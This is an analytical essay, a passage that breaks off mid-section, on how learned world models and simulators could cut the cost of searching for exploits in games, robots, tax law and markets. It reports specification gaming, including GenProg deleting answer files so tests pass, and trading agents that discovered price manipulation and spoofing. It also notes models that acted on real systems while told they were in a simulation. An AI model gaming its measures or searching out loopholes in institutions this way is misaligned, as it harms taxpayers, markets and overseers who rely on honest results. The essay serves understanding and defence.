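# Learned simulators and the cost of searching for real-world exploits

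## Why the price of real trials matters

In AI research, an *exploit* or *loophole* is a course of action that scores well by a system's rules or measures in a way its designers did not intend. Programs have found many exploits since the 1990s, mostly through *exploit search*, which means trying many courses of action and keeping the ones that score well. Most of this searching has taken place in *simulators*, which return the likely result of an action without anyone performing it on the real system. Some simulators are physics engines that programmers wrote by hand. Others, called *world models*, are neural networks that have learned from data how some part of the world behaves. If simulators become good enough, they will weaken an old reason for believing that exploit search cannot reach tax systems or financial markets, which is that a million failed attempts on the real systems would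 be too expensive.

### A bug in Q\*bert

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of programs that surprised the people running them. In one, a team at the University of Freiburg had a neural network play the Atari game Q\*bert. The network was the *policy*, the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. It took in the pixels on the screen and put out a move. The team improved the policy with evolution strategies, a decades-old method. The method makes many copies of the network with small random changes to its internal numbers, runs each copy through the game, and builds the next generation from the copies that scored best.

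Eventually the policy found a sequence of moves that completes the first level without advancing the game to the second. Instead, the platforms start to blink, and the agent rapidly gains points while hopping around more or less aimlessly. The score counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over repeatedly. The best previous score was around 24,000, and this one was nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a slightly different version, had not known about the bug, even though people had been playing the game for decades.

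The procedure found the trick only because each run returned a score and copies with higher scores had more descendants. This required no understanding of why the trick worked, and Lehman and colleagues could not explain why the game fails to advance either.

### The deflationary account

Cases like this one suggest a *deflationary account* of surprising exploits, on which they show extensive search against a flawed measure and no understanding or creativity. It is hard to find anyone who holds the whole account. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues accept the part about the flawed measure in the DeepMind article *Specification gaming* (2020). In their first example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to the misspecified task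 rather than to the learning algorithm, which had worked correctly.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier defends the part about understanding. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), he recalls the Volkswagen engineers who programmed cars to detect an emissions test and to run cleanly only during it. Those engineers knew that they were cheating. Schneier argues that an AI that arrived at the same trick by optimisation would not know this, because it has no concept of cheating.

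There is less agreement about whether these results are creative, though much of the dispute is over what the word means. Lehman and colleagues grant that evolution has no foresight or intention, but they count a result as creative if it is original and effective, and the Q\*bert trick easily qualifies. Krakovna and colleagues also write freely of the "ingenuity" of their agents.

The mechanism matters more, and here the Lehman collection supports the deflationary account better than its tone suggests. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots that had to drive toward a light. The textbook solution wires each wheel to the light sensor on the opposite side, so that the robot steers smoothly to the source. Many of the evolved robots instead spun toward it in lopsided circles, which looked bizarre but worked well. The researchers found that settings which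 produce spinning fill an enormous part of the space of possible controllers, while the textbook solution needs a delicate balance and fills a tiny part, so random variation is much more likely to produce spinning. The result surprised people because they had been thinking about the textbook solution.

Lehman and colleagues add, drawing on theoretical computer science, that for many programs nobody can predict the outcome without running the program. Designers can therefore read their own rules closely and still miss what the rules permit. A search can find what they missed without predicting it, but only by running the system many times.

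### The cost argument

Krakovna and colleagues argue that exploits of simulator bugs are relevant to real systems, even though the real world has no simulator bugs. In their view, the underlying problem is that the designers assumed something false about the environment, which designers of real systems also do. For example, people who build a system to optimise traffic may assume, probably without ever considering it, that the routing infrastructure has no security holes.

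That seems right, and it means real systems have loopholes for a search to find. Whether a blind search could reach them depends on the resources that real trials require.

1. Blind search needs many trials. Each trial returns a score and no reasons, so the next guess is only slightly better than the last. When Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit to tell two signals apart, another case in the Lehman collection, it took 5,000 generations.
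2. A *real trial*, meaning one attempt on the actual system, takes time and money and may do damage. People may also notice it and close the loophole. After the US Congress capped the deduction for property taxes in 2017, some taxpayers tried to beat the cap by paying their 2018 bill early. Schneier recounts that the tax authority ruled on the scheme before the year was out, and mostly disallowed it.
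3. On a system where trials are that expensive, a blind search runs out of time, money or secrecy before it finds anything. With one generation per annual tax return, a search as long as Thompson's would take five thousand years.
4. A dangerous exploit of such a system must therefore come from understanding, which makes most of the trials unnecessary, or from a cheap substitute for trials.

The best-known argument for the second step is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, in part because the outside world limits how fast this can happen. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets the cars drive in more realistic conditions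 and the resulting data improves the software again. That loop has taken more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same wherever an application is hard to simulate and errors have serious consequences. They see "hard limits" in drug testing and economic policy, because societies will not, and in their view should not, let anyone scale up experiments on people at will.

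This supports the cost argument only in part. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about useful products from companies that answer to regulators and customers, whereas someone looking for a harmful exploit doesn't ask for permission. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, made much the same point to Narayanan in a published conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), saying that regulation and public preference slow down helpful uses far more than illegitimate ones. So legal and ethical limits don't constrain the search, but the time a system takes to respond, the money required, and the chance of getting caught still do.

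The argument also doesn't apply where real trials are easy to run. Thompson's search tested circuits directly on a physical chip, and the resulting circuit depended on that chip's manufacturing quirks and on the laboratory's temperature. GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolving their code, worked on real files on a real computer. In one experiment, a candidate repair deleted the files that held the correct answers, and every candidate then received full marks on the test.

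Recommendation engines are a more serious example. Schneier describes them as systems that tried things on users, recorded the results, and did more of whatever raised engagement. They came to recommend extreme content, though nobody had programmed them to. If that account is right, a blind search found an exploit in a human system at full scale, without a simulator or any understanding of the system. This was possible because showing one more video to one more person costs almost nothing.

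Other critics dispute the first step. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page from the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book on AI risk, argues that more and better thinking can often replace a test, because earlier observations already contain the answer. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, reports a related claim that an AI that becomes superhuman at something a laboratory can train, such as writing code, may pick up general skills that carry over to other fields with little feedback. Both claims may be true, but they don't refute the cost argument, because they describe a system that relies on understanding instead of blind search.

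### Tax, finance and law as systems of rules

Schneier has done more than any other writer to extend the worry from games to institutions. He defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated, and any system of rules can have them. The tax code is already close to being software, since it takes a year's financial information as input and produces an amount owed. The US tax laws run to about 2,600 pages, or about 70,000 with regulations and rulings, and much of the complexity lies in how the parts interact. The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" loophole, for example, exists only because of how several countries' laws interact. Companies used it to shift profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to places with little or no tax. Schneier cites an estimate that US companies avoided nearly $200 billion in tax in 2017 alone.

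At present tax lawyers and accountants hunt for such things by hand. Schneier asks what would happen if a multinational gave an AI the tax codes of the whole planet and told it to minimise the bill. It might find dozens of new loopholes, or thousands, and legislatures that need years to fix one known mistake could not keep up. (The same search could help the other side, by testing a bill for loopholes before it passes.)

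Schneier notes that before an AI can start to optimise anything, someone has to set a goal and put all the rules of the environment into a form a computer can process. The AI also needs feedback on how well it is doing. Go provides all of this. Schneier uses these requirements to explain why most known cases of machine-found hacks come from simulated environments. Other environments are more ambiguous, which Schneier counts as a defence for the near term. To invent the curved hockey stick, which exploited a loophole in the sport's rules, an AI would have had to know about the players' bodies and the aerodynamics of the puck as well as the rulebook. Schneier thought finance would probably be the first target, because its rules are meant to be tractable for algorithms. A shorter version for *Wired*, *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (Schneier, 2021), describes the exposed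 systems as "well specified and almost entirely digital".

Language models have become much better at reading ambiguous legal prose since 2021, so the requirement for formal rules is less of a protection than it was. The requirement for feedback is harder to overcome. Software can calculate the tax due on millions of sets of figures at almost no cost, but it can't determine whether an inspector will accept the scheme behind them. The people who prepaid their property tax had their arithmetic right, and most of them still lost. A search that used only the formulas would have counted their scheme as a success. To avoid that mistake, it would need a simulator that includes the officials. Schneier thought it would be a long time before AI could simulate how people behave, alone or in groups. How far anyone can simulate physical, market or human systems is still disputed.

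### What a simulator offers

Experimenters use simulators because they are fast. Lehman and colleagues note that a physics engine often runs much faster than real time, which allows many more generations of search, though it rarely matches the real world exactly. A world model serves the same purpose where nobody can write down the rules. It takes a description of the current state and a proposed action, and predicts what happens next. Given a car's speed, a wet road and a hard turn of the wheel, it might predict a skid. Feeding each prediction back in as the next starting point produces a *rollout*, a simulation of many steps. A search can then try a whole plan using only computation, without anyone outside noticing.

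Searching in a simulator is useful only if the results *transfer*, meaning that what succeeds in the simulator also succeeds in reality. Two more cases from the Lehman collection show how much transfer can vary. In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design a controller for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. Evolution almost immediately produced solutions that scored nearly perfectly, but they did so by applying a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a very gentle landing. On a real deck the same controller would have been disastrous. Antoine Cully and colleagues used a simulator to evolve a large repertoire of gaits for a six-legged robot, and these transferred better. When the robot was later damaged, it used the repertoire to choose a few gaits to test in reality, and in under two minutes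 it found one that worked.

Cully's robot still needed some real trials, but far fewer than a search from scratch would have. Cotra uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate the hoped-for reduction: ten million repetitions in video games might cut the real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to ten thousand. In the same conversation, Narayanan acknowledges that "truly convincing simulations" would count heavily against the speed limit.

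Simulation may remove the cost of real trials, or it may shift that cost to building the simulator and checking its results. It may also bring understanding back. The search can still be as blind as it was in Q\*bert, but a model that correctly predicts how a tax inspector will respond to an untried scheme arguably has some understanding of tax inspectors.

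## Choosing what to search in: an exact copy, a hand-built model or a learned one

Searching for exploits without trials on the real target requires a substitute to run the trials in. If the target is a program, the searcher may be able to run an *exact copy* on another computer. If people understand how the target works, they can write its rules into a *hand-built simulator*. If they have only records of the target's past behavior, they can train a *world model* on them. The choice mostly depends on what the searcher already has, and it largely determines which errors the search will encounter.

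### Exact copies

Board games are the simplest example. The rules of chess are short and complete, so a program that applies them behaves exactly as a real game would. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) point out that planning by search has had huge success in games like chess and Go, where "a perfect simulator is available". AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules, so it could try out hundreds of continuations before each move without misjudging how a move would change the board.

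Software works the same way. Someone with a copy of a tax-preparation program can feed it millions of invented returns, and because the copy is exact, any quirk they find will also be in the copies that accountants use. Each trial takes only computing time. The searcher can also save the program's state, try an action, and then return to the saved state to try another, which isn't possible in the real world.

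An exact copy is hard to get when a program runs only on its owner's servers, as many do. The version matters too. A bug in Q\*bert, for example, turned up in a slightly different version of the game from its developers' own. The copy also includes only the program, so a copy of tax software leaves out the tax inspector. Finally, the copy must be separate from the original, which it isn't always. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes cases in which models that had been told they were in a simulation acted on real systems.

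### Hand-built simulators

A physics engine is a program that calculates how objects move. It stores the shape, mass, position and speed of every object. At each step, which may cover a few thousandths of a second, it adds up the forces, works out which objects are touching and how hard they push on each other, and moves everything accordingly. Its developers need to know mechanics, and its users need to measure the objects they want to simulate.

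Once a simulator exists, trials in it take little effort. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, studied a robot that pushes a T-shaped block into place. A script generated 10,000 episodes of random pushing in the physics engine MuJoCo. They collected about 600 episodes for each task on the real robot, which took one person around six hours. A real robot makes one attempt at a time, and somebody has to put the objects back after each one.

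The errors in a hand-built simulator come from whatever its programmers simplified, measured badly or got wrong. Rigid blocks are fairly easy to model, but rope, cloth, heaps of loose objects and the exact way a rubber fingertip slips on cardboard are much harder. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in their paper on the robot-training system *World4RL*, say that hand-built simulators inevitably depart from real physics. Engineers can reduce the damage by randomly varying the uncertain numbers during training, which they call domain randomisation. Ordinary programming mistakes also cause errors, such as the overflow that Feldt's aircraft-landing controller exploited.

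An *agent-based model* simulates people the way a physics engine simulates objects. The programmer creates a population of artificial traders, taxpayers or firms and gives each a rule of behaviour. The program then runs their actions in turn and records the resulting prices or tax revenues. Writing a realistic model requires knowing how people decide, and no science of behaviour is as exact as mechanics.

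Suppose someone wanted to test tax schemes this way. They would need a rule for how inspectors behave, perhaps that an inspector investigates whenever deductions exceed a certain share of income. A search would quickly find schemes that stay below the threshold, but the results would be useful only if real inspectors followed the same rule.

One advantage of hand-built simulators over learned ones is that their rules apply to any situation someone can describe, including situations that have never occurred. Newton's laws work just as well for a robot that nobody has built, while a world model has to extrapolate from its data.

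### The model-based learning loop

Researchers usually train a world model as part of *model-based reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error, making some or all of its trials inside the model. The standard loop has five steps.

1. **Collect real data.** The agent acts in the real system and records what it observed, what it did and what reward it received.
2. **Fit the model.** A *transition model* learns to predict the next state $s_{t+1}$ from the current state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. A *reward model* learns to predict the reward $r_t$. Both are usually neural networks, and training adjusts them until their predictions match the records.
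3. **Improve the policy on imagined rollouts.** The program picks a state from the records. The policy chooses an action, the transition model predicts the next state, the policy chooses again from there, and so on for a fixed number of steps. Training then makes the actions that led to high predicted rewards more likely.
4. **Act.** The agent uses the improved policy in the real system, where it reaches situations that were not in the earlier records.
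5. **Refit.** The new records join the old ones, and the loop returns to step 2.

Running the policy in the real world and refitting the model to the results corrects the model's errors. If the policy has learned to rely on a wrong prediction, the next real run will probably reveal it, and the model will be refitted to data from that failure. Without real runs and refitting, a policy can settle on a trick that works only in the model, as one did in a 2018 experiment by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber.

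Imagined rollouts are usually short, because errors build up from one prediction to the next. DreamerV3, a system that Danijar Hafner and others built at Google DeepMind, imagines only 15 steps at a time. To take later rewards into account, it uses a *critic*, which is another network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. In simplified form, the value of a rollout is

$$\hat r_0+\gamma\hat r_1+\dots+\gamma^{14}\hat r_{14}+\gamma^{15}v(s_{15}),$$

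where each $\hat r$ is a predicted reward, $v(s_{15})$ is the critic's estimate for the state at the end, and $\gamma$ is a discount of 0.997 per step. With this discount, a reward 333 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. (DreamerV3 actually averages several such sums with different cut-off points.) The critic is learned too, so it is another possible source of error.

World models also give the search a direction. Since the model is a neural network, a program can calculate the *gradient*, which is how a small change in each action would change the predicted reward, instead of getting back only a score. *Dream to Control* (2019) introduced the first Dreamer agent, which improved its policy this way.

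*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) uses a world model to plan each time it chooses an action, whereas Dreamer trains a policy beforehand. A common planning method tries 512 candidate plans, each three steps long, and repeats this six times, which takes 9,216 evaluations of the model for every action. Dream-MPC starts from five plans proposed by a trained policy and improves each with one gradient step, which takes 15 evaluations. It often did better than the larger search on a set of 24 control tasks.

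When Hafner's team built the second Dreamer, they found that following the gradient worked well for controlling simulated bodies, but that plain trial and score worked substantially better for Atari games. A gradient also leads towards the model's mistakes as readily as towards real rewards, and Spieler and Behnke subtract a penalty from plans whose value is uncertain. Still, a search inside a world model may need far fewer simulated trials than a blind search needs in reality.

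### From Dyna to Dreamer 4

The loop goes back to Dyna, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton described in 1991. The simplest version kept a table of what had happened after each action in each state. After every real step, it replayed many entries from the table and updated its policy from them, so it could learn from a single real experience several times. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) credit Sutton with the three basic parts of their agent, which are learning a model from past experience, learning behaviour from the model, and acting to gather more experience. Most of the progress since Dyna has been in making the model work for problems far too big for a table.

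MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2019, allows the most direct comparison between a learned model and an exact copy. It plays the same board games as AlphaZero, but plans with a learned model instead of the rules. It converts the position into a list of numbers and predicts a new list for each move it considers. From each list, it predicts the immediate reward, the likely final result and the most promising next moves. The numbers don't have to describe the board, because training only requires these three predictions to match the rewards and results of real games and the moves that the search came to prefer.

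In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength, and planning with its learned model worked as well as planning with the true rules, even with ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari games, longer searches helped much less, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulated continuations per decision. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may have been less accurate in Atari.

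MuZero needed a lot of real play for this. The main Atari version used 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of play at the console's 60 frames a second. Another version needed less play because it searched old games again with the latest network. It used 200 million frames per game, or a bit under 40 days of play, but its median score was about 730% of a human tester's, compared with about 2,040% for the main version.

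A drawback of MuZero's approach for exploit search is that the model learns only what helps it predict reward. If the reward is money saved on tax, the model may not represent the chance that someone notices unless the designer makes detection part of the reward.

Models in **the Dreamer line** predict rewards and also learn to reconstruct what the agent sees. During simulated rollouts, they predict only a compact summary of each state, which is much faster than generating images. The second version could run 2,500 rollouts in parallel on one graphics processor (GPU), and it reached human-level scores on a set of 55 Atari games after 200 million frames of each.

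In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. The hardest was to find a diamond in Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make tools from them. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, and every game takes place in a new, randomly generated world. The researchers rewarded agents for a sequence of 12 items that lead up to the diamond. Every DreamerV3 agent they trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, without any human examples. None of the other methods they ran found a diamond.

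At 20 steps a second, 100 million steps is about 1,400 hours of play. The paper's settings also allow an estimate of how much the agent imagined. Training used each real step about 32 times, and the agent imagined 15 steps ahead each time, which makes about 480 imagined steps for every real one. That is about 48 billion imagined steps, or 76 years of play. Training took 8.9 days on one A100, a data-centre GPU. Each imagined sequence covered less than a second of play, so the agent never imagined a whole game.

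More computing can also reduce the amount of real data needed. On two test tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that larger models and agents that reused each real step more often both needed fewer real steps to learn. For a benchmark that allows only two hours of play per Atari game, they raised the reuse from 32 times to 128. Someone who finds real trials expensive and GPUs cheap can therefore use more computing and run fewer trials, at least within the range these experiments covered.

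**Dreamer 4** trains without any real trials. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it 2,541 hours of recordings of paid contractors playing Minecraft. It learned a world model from the recordings, learned to imitate the players, and then improved on them by practising inside the model. It played the actual game only in the final test, where it found a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long games, or about seven. It made an iron pickaxe, which players need to mine diamonds, in 29% of games, compared with 11% for a large vision-language model that had only learned to imitate the same players.

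Dreamer 4's seven diamonds in a thousand games is a low success rate, and DreamerV3 found diamonds more reliably. But DreamerV3 had simplified crafting commands and could practise in the game, while Dreamer 4 couldn't practise there and had to use a mouse and keyboard as a person does. OpenAI's earlier Minecraft agent, which also used a mouse and keyboard, needed 194,000 hours of practice in the game to get diamonds, on top of 270,000 hours of web video.

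Dreamer 4 used about 1,100 hours more real data than DreamerV3, but its data, unlike DreamerV3's, came from contractors playing normally. Records of ordinary use require no failed attempts, so if such recordings are enough, most of a search can be done before its first real trial. It is less clear how often they are enough for unusual exploits, since ordinary users rarely do anything strange. Training also penalised Dreamer 4's policy for straying far from the way the contractors had played.

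Dreamer 4's world model is good but incomplete. A person playing inside it completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 5 in the best earlier model, partly because that model filled in large structures that nobody had built. But the Dreamer 4 model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Hafner and colleagues call it "far from a full clone of the game". They trained it only on ordinary play, without the extra selection of successful play that they used for the policy, because a model trained on too much success predicts success too easily.

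All of these "real" environments were games, which anyone with the program can copy, so someone looking for exploits in Minecraft would do better to run Minecraft itself. The games stand in for systems that nobody can copy, but they are unrealistically convenient because researchers can generate as much perfectly recorded data as they like.

### What the large video models add

Earlier world models mostly learned one game or one robot from scratch. The large video models of 2025 and 2026 can learn from general footage, which covers far more of the world but rarely records anyone's exact actions. A simulator needs those actions because it has to predict what each one leads to.

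A learned model doesn't need many recorded actions. In one experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's model on all 2,541 hours of video but gave it the keystrokes and mouse movements for only 100 hours. It achieved 85% of the improvement that the full set of actions gave on one measure of how closely its predictions matched the real video, and all of the improvement on another. In a further test, the model was given actions only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape, yet it achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement in two very different-looking regions that it had seen only in video without actions. This suggests that a system could learn most of its physics from the web and need only a small, specific dataset for each new target.

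General models aren't yet precise, though. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from 2025, generates a wide variety of scenes that a user can move around in, but Hafner and colleagues point out that it accepts only camera movements and one generic "interact" button as actions. They add that models of this type still have trouble simulating the exact physics of objects and often need many GPUs to run a single scene.

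In robotics, researchers have had more success training a model for a particular task. Wang and colleagues presented their Interactive World Simulator in July 2026. For each task, it is trained on the 600 or so real episodes described above, which takes about 18 hours on one GPU. The tasks include threading rope through clips and sweeping up piles of small objects, which are hard to simulate with a hand-written physics engine. The model can run a stable simulation for more than ten minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

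Wang and colleagues tested whether demonstrations recorded in the simulator are as good for training as real ones. People operated a simulated robot to record 100 demonstrations per task, and the researchers compared policies trained on these with policies trained on 100 real demonstrations. One type of policy scored 87.9% with simulated data and 90.3% with real data, and another scored 76.2% and 73.6%. A third, more advanced type did noticeably worse with simulated data, scoring 73.1% against 88.8%. The researchers describe the two sources of data as comparable, which seems fair for the first two types but generous for the third.

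They also ran the same policies in the simulator and on the real robot. The correlation between the two sets of scores was between 0.85 and 0.99, depending on the task, and the simulator slightly overestimated performance on three of the four tasks. That is accurate enough to pick the best of several policies before running any of them on the robot. All the starting positions were within the range covered by the simulator's training data, so the result is little evidence of how well the simulator handles unusual situations.

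Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, ran trial-and-error learning inside a video world model. Their robot had to sort bricks from a moving conveyor belt, pack a backpack and close a box. In the world model, the policy starts from a recorded moment and proposes a short series of movements. One network predicts what the cameras would see, and another estimates whether the movements bring the task closer to completion. Success at brick sorting rose from 35% to 85%, at packing from 30% to 85%, and at box closing from 35% to 95%. A standard reinforcement learning method without the world model reduced success at brick sorting to 10%.

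The method required a lot of computation. Training the general video model took 16 H100s (high-end data-centre GPUs) about seven days. Adapting it to each task and training the judging network took 8 GPUs about four more days. The total was roughly 140 GPU-days for the first task and about 30 for each later one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method moves the main bottleneck from physical interaction to computation.

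Real data also remained necessary. In a separate set of tests, success at brick sorting was 5% when real recordings made up 10% of the training mix, peaked at 50% when they made up 60%, and fell to 30% when they made up 90%. The researchers allowed at most two model-generated bursts of movement in a row, because errors accumulate. They also warn that the model can produce physically impossible results in rare situations, and an exploit will often be a rare situation.

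Jiang and colleagues had a related problem with World4RL when a policy tried actions that were rare in the model's training data and training became unstable. They added random actions to that data and tightly limited how far the policy could stray from its usual behaviour. The limit makes the simulator more reliable but the search less likely to find anything surprising.

Video models are slow as well. The Interactive World Simulator produces 15 frames a second and Dreamer 4's model produces 21, which is close to real time. By the estimate above, DreamerV3 imagined around 62,000 compact states a second on an older GPU. Running many simulations in parallel makes up some of the difference, but a search that needs millions of trials would still take a lot of computation. Cosmos, a large world model for robotics, is slower still. Yang and colleagues report that it needed more than ten minutes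 to predict 25 observations, while the model they chose needed less than two seconds.

The table compares the options. It lists computing time instead of prices because the price of a GPU-hour varies. The DreamerV3 figure includes training the model and the policy, but the figures for the three video models cover only running the simulator.

| Simulator | Real data needed | Price per simulated trial | Main source of error |
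|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a program or board game | None, but someone must obtain the program or the full rules | The time the program takes to run | Wrong version or settings; people and systems outside the program |
| Physics engine | Measurements of the objects involved | Computing time, often much less than the real event takes | Simplified contact and materials; wrong measurements; bugs |
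| Agent-based model | Evidence of how people behave | Computing time, which grows with the number of agents | Wrong or missing rules of behaviour |
| MuZero (Atari) | 200 million to 20 billion frames per game | 50 simulated continuations per decision | Learns only what helps to predict reward, likely results and good moves |
| DreamerV3 (Minecraft) | 100 million steps, about 1,400 hours of trials in the game | About 0.6 seconds on one A100 for as many steps as a 30-minute game | Errors that build up over a rollout; the critic's estimates |
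| Dreamer 4 (Minecraft) | 2,541 hours of recorded play and no trials | Nearly an hour on one H100 for an hour-long game | 9.6-second memory; unreliable inventory |
| Interactive World Simulator (robot tasks) | About 600 episodes per task, or six hours of one person's work | About 13 seconds on a consumer graphics card for a 20-second episode | Slight optimism; situations outside the recorded range |
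| RISE (robot tasks) | Large robot datasets, plus demonstrations and failed attempts for each task | Under two seconds for 25 predicted observations | Errors that build up after two bursts of movement; rare situations |

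## Checking that the simulator contains the loophole

A *missing loophole* is an exploit that works in reality but that no search inside a given simulator can find. It is easy to overlook because the simulated search ends without finding it, whereas a real trial will expose an exploit that works only in the simulator. This matters most to people who use simulation for defence. A legislature might search a simulated tax system for loopholes, find none and pass the bill, when the search failed only because the simulator was too simple.

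Some exploits follow from the simulator's rules even though nobody foresaw them, and a longer search may eventually find them. The Q\*bert bug was in the game's code, so every exact copy of that version contains it. A program that applies the tax laws of every country involved contains the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, but one that applies only American law does not. Other exploits depend on a mechanism that the simulator leaves out, such as the way other traders react to a large order, and searching that simulator for longer will never find them.

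### Price manipulation in an artificial market

Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, ran the same kind of search in two simulated markets. The only difference was that the program's trades moved the price in the first market, as real trades do, while prices in the second followed a fixed record. The second arrangement, called *backtesting*, is the usual way to evaluate a trading program.

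The market had one stock and 900 simulated traders, who took turns to place an order for one share. Each trader predicted the stock's return with the formula

$$r=\frac{w_1\log(P_f/P)+w_2\log(P/P_{\text{past}})+w_3\,\epsilon}{w_1+w_2+w_3},$$

where $P$ is the latest price, $P_f$ is the stock's fundamental value of 10,000, $P_{\text{past}}$ is an earlier price and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Because of the first term, traders expect a cheap stock to rise. Because of the second, they expect a recent trend to continue. Each trader had its own random weights.

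The AI trader was a list of 800 actions, each of which was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. A genetic algorithm started with 10,000 random lists, ran each one through the simulated market and scored it by its profit, counting any leftover shares at the fundamental value. It kept the 400 best lists unchanged for the next generation and replaced most of the others with splices of two good lists. It then gave each action in the lists outside the top 400 a one-in-five chance of being redrawn at random. It repeated this for 1,500 generations, or 15 million simulated markets.

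In the market that responded to its trades, the best list bought heavily at the start and drove the price up. Other traders followed the trend, so the price kept rising even though the program was now buying much less. The program then sold them its shares at the higher prices. Mizuta had not programmed this plan, and calls the result "nothing but market manipulation". Against the fixed prices, the best list mostly just bought shares while they were below their fundamental value.

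A little algebra shows why. If $a_t$ is 1 for a purchase, −1 for a sale and 0 for no action, and we ignore the gap between buying and selling prices, the profit from a list is

$$\sum_t a_t\,(P_f-P_t).$$

With fixed prices, no action affects any later $P_t$, so each term can be maximized separately. The best list buys whenever the price is below 10,000 and sells whenever it is above. Manipulation is profitable only if a purchase now raises the price of a later sale, and the fixed record has no such link, so another 15 million runs would have made no difference. Leaving out the user's own effect on the market also makes ordinary strategies look too good. Such a simulator "overstates profits and understates risk", according to *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026).

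Mizuta ran the whole procedure only once, with one set of simulated traders, and never tested the result in a real market. One run is enough to show that a search can find manipulation without anyone intending it, which was Mizuta's question, but it gives little evidence of how easily this happens. Every candidate also faced the same traders with the same random numbers, so the search fitted the winning list of 800 actions to one particular history, and nobody could use that list as a strategy elsewhere.

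The settings made manipulation easier too. Mizuta drew the weight on trends from a range a hundred times wider than the range for the weight on fundamental value, so most of the traders were strong trend-followers. The program could also trade about once for every ten orders from the other traders, which made it a very large player in a small market. Mizuta checked that the market produced occasional extreme price changes and clusters of volatile periods, as real markets do, but those checks did not directly test how far one trader can push the price.

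### The right response and the right actions

A simulator that includes some price response may still lack the loophole, because the loophole can depend on the exact form of that response. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies a trader who makes 21 trades and must end with no shares. Buying $v$ shares permanently raises the price by $\theta v^{\delta}$, and selling $v$ shares lowers it by the same amount. Each trade also costs $\kappa v^2$.

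They set $\delta$ to 0.1, which means that buying twice as much raises the price by only 7% more. The trader can therefore push the price up with 20 small purchases and sell everything in one go at the end. If $\delta$ is 1 instead, so that the response is proportional to the size of the trade, their equations reduce to an expected profit of

$$\left(\tfrac{\theta}{2}-\kappa\right)\sum_t v_t^2.$$

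With their values of $\theta=0.0001$ and $\kappa=0.0003$, every sequence of trades loses money. If a programmer assumed a proportional response for simplicity, the simulated market would react to trades but still lack the loophole.

Tsaknaki and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning agent that did not know these equations. After 500 practice runs, it made a small but statistically significant profit when random price movements were low or moderate, though the reward formula favoured trading in one direction, which helped the agent. At the highest level of randomness, which the researchers had estimated from real Microsoft share prices, no method made a measurable profit over 1,000 test runs, even with the true equations. A simulator can therefore contain a loophole that is too faint for a search of reasonable length to detect.

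The simulated agent must also be able to take the actions that the exploit requires. *Spoofing* means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2023) put a simple profit-maximising agent into a simulated market and found that it discovered spoofing on its own. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) add in *The Agentic Regulator* that such an agent can discover spoofing as long as it can place and cancel orders. Mizuta's program could only trade immediately at the best available price, so it could not have found spoofing in any number of runs, however realistic the other traders were.

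### Circuits that used more than their wiring

A programmer can add a price response to a market simulator once somebody thinks of it, but in electronics, people may not know which mechanism to add even after a search has exploited it. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the best-known example, the circuit from the Lehman collection that tells two tones apart.

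The experiment used a chip of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can rewrite. Thompson gave the search a block of 100 cells, configured by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to produce one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. It had no clock for timing the tones, and each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones. Many people thought the task was impossible.

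Each generation had 50 candidates, and each candidate ran on the actual chip for about five seconds. The whole search took about 250,000 trials over two to three weeks. Nobody had to supervise the trials, and no configuration could damage the chip.

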